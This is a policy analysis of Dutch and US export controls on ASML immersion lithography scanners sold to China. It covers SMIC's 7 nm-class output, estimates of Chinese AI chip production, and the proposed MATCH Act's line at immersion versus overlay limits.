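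China's share of ASML's sales rose most sharply just before the first overlay limit. It went from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, Caixin Global reported. The Dutch government announced its controls in March, and they took effect in September. Chinese customers may have been stockpiling, but ASML's 2023 annual report, quoted by TechPowerUp, attributes the rise to a backlog of orders. Demand had exceeded supply in the previous two years, so Chinese customers had received far fewer machines than they ordered. ASML filled those orders when other customers postponed deliveries.

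Both explanations can be true, since a chipmaker that fears a ban has good reason to order early and accept every machine it is offered. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), which argues for stricter controls, says slow Dutch regulation gave Chinese companies about two years to stockpile.

Orders by model show a clearer effect. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero after the Dutch limit took effect. Orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The limit therefore stopped sales of the models it covered, and Chinese buyers switched to the best model it didn't cover.

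Sales also held up after September 2024, when the Netherlands began to require a licence for the 1980i. ASML had expected China's share to be around 25% in 2025, and said in its annual report that its Chinese DUV business was stronger than anticipated. Its worldwide immersion revenue rose by €0.6 billion that year, while its sales of older DUV types fell. These totals do not show how many immersion scanners went to China, but nothing in them suggests that the Dutch government was refusing most licences.

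Lithography tools were only part of a broader rise in Chinese purchases of chipmaking equipment. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five toolmakers in their 2024 financial years, 66% more than in 2022, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. That was 39% of the companies' combined revenue. TrendForce (2025) reported shares of 44% at Tokyo Electron, 42% at Lam and 41% at KLA. In 2024, ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment and services to Chinese companies that were already on an American restricted list. The committee did not claim that any toolmaker had broken the law.

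### How many immersion scanners China has

There is no official count. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) estimates that 350 are in operation, together worth more than $25 billion, but does not explain the estimate. @lithos_graphein appears to be the Graphien of the 2023 primer.

Sales figures offer a partial check on the estimate of 350 immersion scanners in China. ASML sold 129 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024, and the American Enterprise Institute multiplied this by the Chinese share of 70% to get about 90 machines, worth $5 to 7 billion. At that rate, a fleet of 350 would take about four years to buy. That is plausible, because Chinese factories had been buying immersion scanners for years, though in smaller numbers. The two estimates also imply similar prices, of roughly $55 to 80 million a machine.

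Neither number shows how many scanners are used to make advanced chips. A national total includes scanners in factories that make older types of chips and in any foreign-owned factories, and some of the scanners bought in 2024 may still have been in storage or awaiting installation.

### What SMIC has made with them

SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by 2022, a year before any overlay limit. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to find out how they were made, identified a Bitcoin-mining processor as SMIC's first 7 nm-class chip (*SMIC's Next Generation Process*). SMIC's second version of the process, N+2, appeared in Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor in 2023. In December 2025, TechInsights identified a third version, N+3, in the Kirin 9030 (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*).

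The most detailed public measurements of N+3 come from the laboratory of the research firm SemiAnalysis. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) compares the Kirin 9030 with a cheap phone processor that TSMC makes on its N6 process. The laboratory sliced both chips and measured the cross-sections with an electron microscope.

| Measurement | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
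|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |
| Distance between gates | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Tightest metal pitch | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Patterning of the tightest metal layer | Quadruple | Double |

The density figure is a weighted average for two common circuits. Part of SMIC's small lead over TSMC's N6 comes from design, so the lead does not mean that SMIC prints better. SMIC saves space by placing the electrical contact directly above the active part of the transistor, which N6 does not do.

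SemiAnalysis treats N+3 as equivalent to TSMC's N6, while heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* places it closest to improved 7 nm processes such as TSMC's N7. The difference is small, since N6 is a development of TSMC's 7 nm technology. Both agree with TechInsights that N+3 is still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

A teardown cannot identify which scanner was used to make a chip. STEEL Team and colleagues could distinguish double from quadruple patterning, but they did not try to assign any layer to a particular wavelength. The belief that SMIC used immersion scanners rests on the export records and on chip patterns that such scanners can produce. For example, the transistor fins have a pitch of about 32 nm, which is consistent with SMIC printing lines at a 128 nm pitch and then using spacers to divide that pitch by four. An immersion scanner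 can easily print a 128 nm pitch.

The exact models SMIC uses are less certain. SMIC made N+3 with equipment bought before 2022 and some Chinese tools, according to 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*. The House Select Committee on the CCP says SMIC can use the 1980i for 7 nm chips, but also notes that Chinese companies bought the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i until the Dutch restricted them. SMIC's advanced lines could therefore contain machines from both sides of the 1.50 nm limit.

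### What the lack of EUV has cost

Comparing SMIC's process with TSMC's N6 gives a fair idea of the wavelength limit's effect. SMIC reached a similar density but had to use quadruple patterning for its tightest metal layer, which added process steps and left less tolerance for error. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's and that its yield, the share of chips that work, may be as low as 20%.

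Those estimates come from outside SMIC and concern a process that SMIC was still developing. For N+3, a TechInsights analyst quoted by 3DTested expected "significant yield challenges" because of the tight metal pitch. A teardown cannot reveal the yield because only working chips reach customers. Good yields on the Kirin 9030 would not prove much about AI chips, because the Kirin measures about 140 mm² and AI processors are usually several times larger, which makes a random defect more likely to ruin them.

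Huawei's phones also use much more power than competing phones. STEEL Team and colleagues found that Apple's low-power core is 20% faster than Huawei's best core and uses 1 watt instead of 4.5. They attribute the gap to Huawei's core designs as well as to SMIC's process, so the gap overstates the effect of lithography. Chinese factories were already behind TSMC before the Netherlands blocked EUV in 2019.

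Working without EUV should get harder with each generation. SemiAnalysis estimates that a future N+4 process could reach 138 million transistors per mm², about the density of TSMC's N5, but SMIC would probably need quadruple patterning on two more metal layers. Each change is feasible alone, but together they would make N+4 a harder step than N+3 was. @lithos_graphein concludes that the chips China can make with its present scanners will gradually become obsolete. Huawei hopes to avoid this by stacking layers of logic, which puts more transistors into the same area without finer printing.

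### What the overlay limits have added

SMIC developed N+1 and N+2 before the overlay limits existed, so the limits did not keep it from reaching 7 nm. It may have developed N+3 on older machines too. The limits could still reduce its chip output by lowering yields or leaving it short of scanners.

A rough calculation suggests that yields could fall. By Mack and Adel's method, a pitch of 32.5 nm leaves about 2 nm for steady overlay error. The 1980Di's guaranteed single-machine overlay is 0.6 nm worse than the 2050i's, nearly a third of that allowance. The comparison is imprecise because the guaranteed figures also include random errors and SMIC's process surely differs from the one in Mack and Adel's example. Still, a factory that could buy only the 1980 series would probably have to discard more chips, reprint more wafers, or print its hardest layers on better machines it already owned.

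A shortage of scanners is a less convincing explanation for today's output. Nikkei's sources, cited in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), said China was making fewer than 20,000 wafers (presumably per month) of 7 nm-class or better chips in early 2026. They gave a target of 100,000 within one to two years, and some mentioned another 500,000 by 2030.

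The American Enterprise Institute calculates that one scanner could expose at most 2.4 million wafers a year, and says that a 7 nm chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, about a dozen of which require two to four exposures. If twelve steps need four exposures each, a wafer needs about 116 exposures in total. The next table assumes that immersion scanners make all of these exposures, though in practice they would make fewer, and that they run at half their maximum output.

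| Advanced wafers a month | Status | Immersion scanners needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Upper end of output in early 2026 | about 23 |
| 100,000 | Target within one to two years | about 116 |
| 600,000 | More ambitious target for 2030 | about 700 |

Even if the real requirement were three times as high, current output would occupy only about 70 of the estimated 350 scanners. Most of the fleet must be doing other work, or something other than the number of scanners must be limiting advanced production. Meeting the 2030 target would take about twice as many scanners as China is thought to have, so restrictions on future sales could matter much more for that target than past restrictions have for current output.

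The American Enterprise Institute draws a more alarming conclusion from similar numbers, estimating that the 90 scanners China bought in 2024 could support several million 7 nm-class wafers a year. That is the maximum if the scanners run nonstop and make nothing else. The whole country actually produced fewer than 240,000 a year if Nikkei's figure is monthly, so the number of scanners is a poor measure of how many advanced chips China makes.

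Other forecasts are also production targets. UBS reported hearing from the industry that China aimed for 150,000 to 160,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2027, according to Improve the News' *Will SMIC begin mass production of 5nm or 5nm-class logic chips*. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, has reportedly started 7 nm production too, but heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* gives a figure of only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

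SMIC's published results don't resolve this, because most of the chips it makes are not advanced. AnySilicon reported that SMIC's total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 was equivalent to 1.097 million 200 mm wafers a month. In 300 mm wafers, that is about 490,000 a month, so Nikkei's figure for all of China's advanced output would be about 4% of SMIC's capacity. SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter, but its co-chief executive attributed the unexpected growth to products such as power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*.

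### How many AI chips China makes

Estimates for the same year for Huawei's Ascend processors, the best-known Chinese AI chips, differ by a factor of four. The first four rows come from the House Select Committee on the CCP and the last from the American Enterprise Institute.

| Estimate | Year | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| US government assessment of domestic production | 2025 | At most 200,000 Ascend chips |
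| Press reports | 2025 | Equivalent of 250,000 Ascend 910Cs |
| Independent analysis | 2025 | 800,000 Ascend 910Cs |
| The same analysis, if high-bandwidth memory stays scarce | 2026 | About 300,000 Ascend 910Cs |
| Huawei's target | 2026 | 1.6 million logic dies |

Much of the disagreement for 2025 comes from counting different things. The American Enterprise Institute also puts shipments at 800,000, but reports that most of them used wafers that TSMC made and China imported before sanctions took effect. Those chips count toward Huawei's sales but not China's production. That would leave fewer than 400,000 from SMIC, which is much closer to the government's figure. The 2026 target counts dies, the individual pieces cut from a wafer, and a processor can contain more than one.

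All of these quantities are small compared with the more than 14 million AI chips that American companies were expected to produce and deploy in the United States in 2025, many of them two to four times as powerful as a 910C.

Analysts disagree about what limits production in 2026. The forecast of 300,000 assumes a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If that is right, better scanners at SMIC would not increase the output of finished AI chips. But *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited 7 nm-class capacity as the immediate constraint. In that case, better overlay could raise output by increasing the number of good chips per wafer. The American Enterprise Institute, by contrast, considers China's scanners almost certainly sufficient for Huawei's target of 1.6 million dies.

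Memory makers also depend on immersion scanners, and CXMT has advanced despite the limits. Some of the phones that STEEL Team and colleagues examined contained CXMT memory packaged in November 2025, with a density of about 0.3 gigabits per mm², above the 0.20 at which the American definition of advanced DRAM starts. According to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about seven times that of a year earlier, but DRAM prices had risen sharply, so its output grew less than its revenue.

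### Other causes of the same results

Two conditions make the overlay limits look weaker than they are. Chinese factories stockpiled scanners and still get them serviced, so the full effect of a sales limit may appear only when machines wear out or a factory needs to expand. State money also lets chipmakers tolerate low yields that would ruin a commercial company. The House Select Committee on the CCP estimates that the Chinese government's main chip fund has raised about $100 billion in three rounds, in addition to $73 billion of direct state funding between 2014 and 2021. TrendForce reported that SMIC alone invested $8.1 billion in 2025.

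Other restrictions could cause effects that seem to come from the overlay limits. The American rules of December 2024 also covered measuring tools, software and more factories, as ASML told investors, so a drop in yields after that date could come from poorer measurement rather than poorer scanners. Huawei also lacks access to American chip-design software, and the controls on HBM directly limit the number of finished AI processors.

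Controls on named companies also make the comparison harder. The House Select Committee concluded that SMIC's advanced capacity had grown little since the United States put the company on the Entity List in 2020 and added countrywide equipment controls in 2022. Both measures came before the first overlay limit. The listing still allowed licensed sales to SMIC. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates between 2021 and 2024, and BIS approved 110 and denied 22. The approved equipment was probably for less advanced production.

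Chipmakers also learn from each other. SemiAnalysis reports that the Chinese government directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong. If Hua Hong's output rises in 2027, the increase will be partly due to SMIC's earlier work with scanners it bought before the limits.

### Evidence that would isolate the overlay limits

The best test would be for SMIC to print the same layer of the same chip on an NXT:2050i and an NXT:1980i in one factory. Differences in overlay and in the numbers of reprinted wafers and working chips would show how much the 1.50 nm limit hinders production. Comparing whole factories would be less reliable, since they also differ in their engineers, other tools and experience with the process.

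SMIC has no reason to publish such results, but ASML may have some of the data. @lithos_graphein writes that the scanners generate machine data that even the chipmakers using them cannot see. That data could show how accurately each scanner model performs in Chinese factories, though probably not how many finished chips work.

Governments could also ask ASML for delivery data by model, factory and installation date. The House Select Committee has already obtained order data by model, which show the switch from the 2050i to the 1980i. These delivery data would show whether the scanners bought in 2023 and 2024 went into use or into storage, and whether advanced output rose faster at the factories that received the better models.

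An outside laboratory could buy many Kirin processors made in different months and measure how far the vias sit from the wires they should meet. If the errors grew as SMIC expanded its lines with 1980-series machines, that would suggest the overlay limit was hurting production. The test would underestimate the harm, because SMIC discards the chips with the worst errors before sale.

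## Should the line be drawn at overlay or at immersion itself?

When the Dutch overlay limit ended sales of the NXT:2050i to China, Chinese chipmakers ordered the NXT:1980i instead. The MATCH Act would leave them no immersion scanner to switch to. Both versions of the bill, as introduced in April 2026, cover every immersion scanner, and the House version adds "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics".

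### What the bills would require

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) with ten cosponsors from both parties. Senator Pete Ricketts, also a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) eleven days later. Both bills set the same timetable, starting on the day the act becomes law.

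| Deadline | What the US government must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Start negotiating with allies that make the equipment, so that they adopt the same controls |
| 60 days | Give Congress a list of the equipment and factories that the act covers |
| 90 days | Brief Congress on the negotiations |
| 150 days | Issue controls on American-made equipment and report which allies have aligned |
| 240 days | Report on any ally for which the agencies used a one-time waiver of up to 90 days |

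After the MATCH Act's deadline, the United States would extend its own controls to equipment from allies that had not aligned theirs. It could claim jurisdiction over a scanner directly or restrict the use of essential American components in it. A scanner would fall under American jurisdiction if it contained any American content or a chip that the government presumes was made with American technology. BIS has had a similar rule for the strictest tier since December 2024, but exempts shipments from the Netherlands and Japan. Under the Act, an ally could avoid American licensing only by imposing equivalent controls itself.

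The act would require a licence to sell or service covered equipment anywhere in China, and officials would have to refuse it. Senate Democrats describe the bill as prohibiting both sales and servicing "to any destination within a country of concern". A Chinese factory that makes only 28 nm chips on a 1980Di could therefore lose support from ASML's engineers as well as the chance to buy another machine. The bills define servicing broadly, including installation, repair, remote diagnosis, firmware updates, training and maintenance advice.

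Both bills exempt existing factories that remain under a non-Chinese company's control. A Korean chipmaker could keep equipping its current factory in China but could not equip a new one there.

The act also contains an end-user control, which covers Chinese-owned factories that make advanced-node chips and every factory, whatever it produces, owned by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or any Chinese toolmaker. These factories would lose access to everything that American export rules can cover. An SMIC line making 28 nm chips could not import even a dry scanner or ordinary tubing.

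ChinaTalk describes the House and Senate versions as identical in substance, though the Senate version puts more weight on positive incentives for allies. The two versions do treat immersion scanners the same way, but their texts as introduced differ in other ways.

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| When a Chinese tool counts as an equivalent | Comparable to the market leader's product and in "high volume", which the bill does not define | Enough volume for 75% of demand from China and the other countries of concern, and advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be indifferent or prefer it |
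| When American controls reach an ally's exports | Unless the agencies certify that all allies have aligned | After the agencies certify that diplomacy with that ally has failed |
| Factories linked to the named companies | Includes any they have ever owned and any that manufacture at their direction | Limited to current ownership, operation or control, and to partners |
| Expiry | After five years | None |

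The rule on when American controls take effect could matter most to the Netherlands. The controls take effect by default under the House bill, while the Senate bill requires the agencies to find first that they have exhausted diplomatic channels and that further delay would materially undermine national security. An administration that preferred to keep negotiating could be slow to make that finding.

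The House wording on past ownership targets chipmakers that move production into new companies faster than BIS can list them. But both bills also cover entities with a joint venture or research agreement with a named company, which could extend the controls to many ordinary business partners.

### From committee to the defence bill

On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 36 to 8 to approve an amended substitute for the MATCH Act's introduced text, according to wtfvote.us. In July lawmakers moved to add the act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). By late November the act was part of the Senate's defence bill.

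In early December, it still seemed uncertain whether the defence bill would include the MATCH Act. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, called the act too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). But Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had already approved the three export-control bills for inclusion, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports. On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which included the MATCH Act.

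McGuire, the former White House official, says the new text is softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical advanced tools that China can now buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). His description does not name the tools, so it is unclear whether they still include every immersion scanner. The text also presses allies to stop servicing tools at Chinese chip factories, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

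As of 9 December the bill was not yet law. The House could vote on it that week, and it would then need the Senate's approval and the president's signature. Whatever happens to the bill, BIS or an allied government could set a limit at immersion by regulation.

### What a limit at immersion would change

An immersion scanner has water between its last lens and the wafer. Officials can tell from the product page whether a scanner uses immersion, so drawing the line there avoids the questions about testing that an overlay limit raises.

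An immersion limit is also hard to design around. A manufacturer would have to remove the water, which would raise the finest printable half pitch from 38 nm to about 65 nm.

These qualities matter more in a statute than in a regulation. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the bill as writing export controls into law. BIS corrected its DRAM definition within about six weeks when the figures proved wrong, but Congress would probably take much longer to correct an overlay limit. If lawmakers want a limit that can go years without revision, immersion is the safer choice.

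The distinction is less clear for parts. The bills cover components of immersion scanners, and ASML's NXT series includes both immersion and dry models. If an immersion model and a dry model share a part, officials would have to decide whether it is a component of an immersion scanner. In the export control list, the term "specially designed" covers similar cases, but the bills don't use that term for these components.

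Moving the limit would add few new machines to those that already need a licence, because the American limit of 2.40 nm probably covered every new immersion scanner ASML was selling in 2023. The larger effect would be to make officials refuse licences they can now grant. The table shows how this would affect sales from the Netherlands to a Chinese-owned factory that makes only 28 nm chips and has no link to the named companies.

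| Scanner | Present rules | MATCH Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| NXT:2050i | Dutch licence, case by case | Denial |
| NXT:1980Di | Dutch licence, case by case | Denial |
| Used NXT:1965Ci | Outside the Dutch overlay limits | Denial |
| NXT:1470 (dry) | Outside the Dutch overlay limits | Not automatically covered |

Governments could have much the same effect on new sales by keeping the 2.40 nm limit and refusing every licence. They could also require a licence for all immersion scanners, as Japan seems to do, and still approve sales to mature factories. The choice between overlay and immersion is therefore separate from the choice between licensing and a ban, although the April bills combine them.

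The act could also cover dry scanners. The minimum list includes immersion scanners, but the agencies must also identify any equipment that China does not make in sufficient volume and at comparable quality. Neither bill sets a minimum level of performance, so the agencies could add ASML's dry models if Chinese dry scanners are clearly worse.

### What immersion misses and what it catches

A limit at immersion would mainly affect mature production, since advanced chips probably occupy no more than about a fifth of China's immersion scanners.

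A mature factory could try to use dry scanners instead. A dry 193 nm scanner with a resolution of 65 nm can print lines at a pitch of 130 nm, and splitting a layer between two masks reduces that to 65 nm. This is fine enough for the 90 nm pitch of a 32 nm logic process. But the factory would need extra exposures and etching steps for layers that an immersion scanner prints in one exposure, so its chips would cost more.

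By the same arithmetic, a dry scanner could in theory produce the parallel lines for an advanced chip. Self-aligned quadruple patterning divides a 130 nm pitch by four, which gives 32.5 nm, the tightest metal pitch in SMIC's N+3 process. Cutting and connecting those lines would be much harder, because a dry scanner cannot print openings close together, so the factory would have to divide them among many more masks. A ban on immersion would therefore make advanced chips far less practical to produce, but it would not make every step impossible.

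An overlay limit can distinguish between more and less precise immersion scanners, but a fixed limit loses this advantage over time. As overlay improves and manufacturers stop making older models, every new immersion scanner eventually becomes precise enough to be controlled, and the limit then has the same effect on new sales as a rule covering all immersion scanners. Governments can avoid this only by lowering the limit, which frees older designs from control, or by accepting that manufacturers may build a deliberately less precise model for factories that make less advanced chips.

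Such a model might be a reasonable compromise. 32 nm logic can tolerate an overlay of roughly 15 nm, so an immersion scanner with an overlay of 5 nm would still be three times as precise as needed, but it would be poorly suited to 7 nm production. A ban based on immersion itself would prohibit its sale in China. However, officials would have to make sure that a software update or better sensors could not restore the missing precision after delivery.

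### The sponsors and the Dutch government

The sponsors of the MATCH Act want to close two gaps. Chinese companies use subsidiaries and front companies to get around controls on named buyers, and they turn to companies in allied countries for tools and servicing that American companies may not provide. Baumgartner says the act would keep the world's most advanced chipmaking equipment out of China. Ricketts considers this necessary to stop China from developing its own chip industry, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*.

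ChinaTalk also argues that the rules are unfair to American toolmakers, which have to stay away from advanced Chinese factories while allied companies earn as much as 25% of their income from servicing tools in China. This is a good reason to align the rules on servicing, etching and deposition, where American companies compete, but a weaker reason for a limit at immersion, because no American company makes immersion scanners.

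The best security argument for drawing the line at immersion is that a scanner that prints 28 nm chips today can print 7 nm chips later, and China would need several hundred more immersion scanners to reach its more ambitious target for 2030. Refusing sales to mature factories would remove the need to predict which ones will switch to advanced chips. Opponents can reply that this punishes many factories for what a few might do, and that the oldest machines in the ban are far from the most advanced. An overlay limit of 2.40 nm already covers the better models.

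The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States deciding what ASML may sell. It told Politico that the act's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). It also pointed to economic risks for ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). On 4 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced that the cabinet would write to Congress, after the lower house of parliament made a similar decision (Nieuws.nl, *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML*, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, planned to argue against the act in Washington on 9 and 10 December.

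The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, supports the Dutch position and says allies must agree on export controls through consultation. A senior European official said that when Europeans complained, the White House described the act as Congress's own initiative.

ChinaTalk gives the strongest reply. American officials have negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan for years, and the act would give them another five months. Both countries already tacitly accept American jurisdiction when it helps keep banned tools from reaching China through third countries. The act also threatens the revenue of particular companies rather than either country's security.

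The United States tried this with less success in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to continue, and the administration withdrew the order a few months later. According to ChinaTalk, the MATCH Act is different because it follows long negotiations, and because Europe regarded the pipeline as vital to its energy security.

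The bills accept any allied policy that has "the same practical effect", so the Dutch government could keep a licensing rule that does not mention China and refuse applications to export there in practice. But it would have to give up deciding case by case, which it wants to keep doing. The same objection would apply to an American demand for a 2.40 nm limit, but not to an immersion limit that the Netherlands chose itself.

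### Would a ban help Chinese toolmakers?

ASML argues that the law would speed up the development of Chinese alternatives to its machines, but it has a large financial interest in the outcome. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the act would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, about as much as the company expected to earn in China in 2026. JPMorgan estimates that the act would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, 葉 reports. Since China provides about 20% of sales, JPMorgan seems to expect ASML to keep or replace roughly half of that business.

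A company's financial interest does not make its argument wrong. A Chinese factory that can buy a 1980i has little reason to risk its production on an untested domestic scanner. If it could not buy a 1980i, it would have to buy the domestic machine and help the manufacturer improve it. The manufacturer would then get the revenue and production data it needs to develop a reliable tool.

In *Never Interrupt the Enemy* (November 2026), @lithos_graphein similarly argued that permitted sales keep Chinese toolmakers out of their own market, so Washington should not hurry to close the gap before Chinese scanners arrive. The switch from the 2050i to the 1980i offers some support for this argument.

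The best reply is that China is developing scanners anyway. The government has treated dependence on foreign tools as a strategic risk since well before the MATCH Act, and it can pay factories to test domestic machines. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company, while ASML was still selling immersion scanners in China. Sales may slow the spread of Chinese machines but have not prevented their development. They also let China make more chips in the meantime, which is what the sponsors want to avoid.

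The two sides therefore disagree mostly about timing. A ban would immediately reduce China's production capacity, while the loss of the Chinese market would hurt ASML and help its Chinese competitors over many years. A government has more reason to accept that trade-off if it expects the next few years of AI development to be decisive than if it expects a long competition.

The servicing ban raises a separate problem, because @lithos_graphein warns that Chinese engineers could study and copy the installed machines that ASML would have to abandon. A factory that depends on ASML for parts and calibration has a strong reason not to take a scanner apart. If ASML can no longer help, that reason disappears, and a broken machine may be worth more as a model to copy than as a production tool.

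China has owned immersion scanners for many years, though, and could have taken one apart at any time. Dismantling a lens also does not reveal how to polish and align a new one to the same precision. The ban would probably make more machines and experienced engineers available for copying, but it would not create the opportunity.

The ban's effect on production is also uncertain. ChinaTalk cites experts who think the tools would be inoperable within a year, though Chinese factories could hire the local engineers who service them now. Parts would be harder to replace than the engineers. The lasers in DUV scanners come from suppliers such as Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton in Japan. But a Chinese company, RSLaser, might be able to supply lasers instead, and unauthorised parts suppliers are common in the industry.

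The introduced texts of the bill seem fairly clear about whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could still deliver lasers, because they cover components as well as machines and prohibit almost all exports to the listed factories. ChinaTalk, however, finds the bill too vague to tell. Enforcement is less certain. ChinaTalk expects the administration to do the minimum, and to do more, the government would have to threaten allied companies with fines or the loss of American technology.

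Congress could treat sales and servicing differently. If it banned sales to mature-node factories but allowed servicing to continue, it would limit new capacity while ASML's engineers kept seeing the installed machines, which helps governments detect diversion. A servicing ban makes most sense at factories already known to produce advanced chips, because engineers' visits there would reveal less and the ban would stop more advanced production.

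### China's own scanners

The most detailed public figures for Chinese scanners come from a list of equipment that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published in September 2024 to promote domestic machines. The list includes two dry scanners for 300 mm wafers, which the table compares with two ASML immersion models.

| Scanner | Wavelength | Resolution | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
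| Chinese krypton fluoride, dry | 248 nm | 110 nm or less | 25 nm or less |
| Chinese argon fluoride, dry | 193 nm | 65 nm or less | 8 nm or less |
| ASML NXT:1965Ci, immersion | 193 nm | 38 nm | 2.5 nm on one machine, 4.5 nm matched |
| ASML NXT:1980Di, immersion | 193 nm | 38 nm | 1.6 nm on one machine, 2.5 nm matched |

The argon fluoride machine has the resolution of Nikon's dry scanners, and its 8 nm overlay error is well above that of ASML's older immersion models. The list does not specify how the manufacturers measured overlay, so an exact comparison is impossible. Some early readers mistakenly took the 8 nm figure to mean that the machine could make 8 nm chips.

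An overlay of 8 nm is adequate for single exposures at 65 nm, where the tolerance is about 22 nm, a third of the feature size, but it is poor for multi-patterning. If a factory used two exposures to make lines 32.5 nm wide, an 8 nm error would leave gaps of 24.5 and 40.5 nm where both should be 32.5 nm. Chinese toolmakers have to improve overlay as well as add immersion before their machines can replace the 1980i in advanced production.

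ASML's overlay halved about every eight years, and at that pace a manufacturer starting at 8 nm would need about 14 years to reach 2.4 nm. Chinese companies can probably move faster, since they can study existing machines and hire people who have worked on them. The immersion scanner that SMIC was testing in 2025 could shorten the time considerably, but its manufacturer has not published resolution or overlay figures.

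China's EUV work is at an earlier stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government aimed to make working chips with it by 2028, though people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. The team had used parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand, which gives some support to the warning about copying.

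Assessments from 2026 suggest that China still depends on foreign scanners. ChinaTalk judged that China's etching and deposition tools were at or near the level needed for advanced chips, but that its lithography tools were not. It thought losing ASML's machines might stop advanced production for some years. In November, @lithos_graphein wrote that Chinese toolmakers were still racing to build their own versions of the restricted systems.

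China's first immersion scanners to reach volume production will probably have worse overlay than ASML's. If one achieves 4 nm, China's mature factories could buy it instead of ASML's older 2.5 nm models, so a ban on those models would restrict China less. A limit on scanners below 1.50 nm would still keep the best tools out of reach. With overlay tiers, governments can release the older models and keep controlling the newer ones, whereas with an immersion limit they must control all immersion scanners or none.

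The Senate bill contains a test that could manage this change. For immersion scanners to pass it, Chinese manufacturers would have to meet 75% of Chinese demand with machines good enough for advanced chipmakers elsewhere to accept. That would mean producing about 68 scanners a year if demand stayed at the estimated 90 bought in 2024. But both bills place immersion scanners on the minimum list, so they would remain controlled even if they passed. The House bill's five-year expiry would at least force Congress to reconsider the limit by about the end of 2031. A more precise law could require a licence for all immersion scanners, set a presumption of denial for those with an overlay below a stated figure, and let officials adjust that figure as Chinese machines improve.
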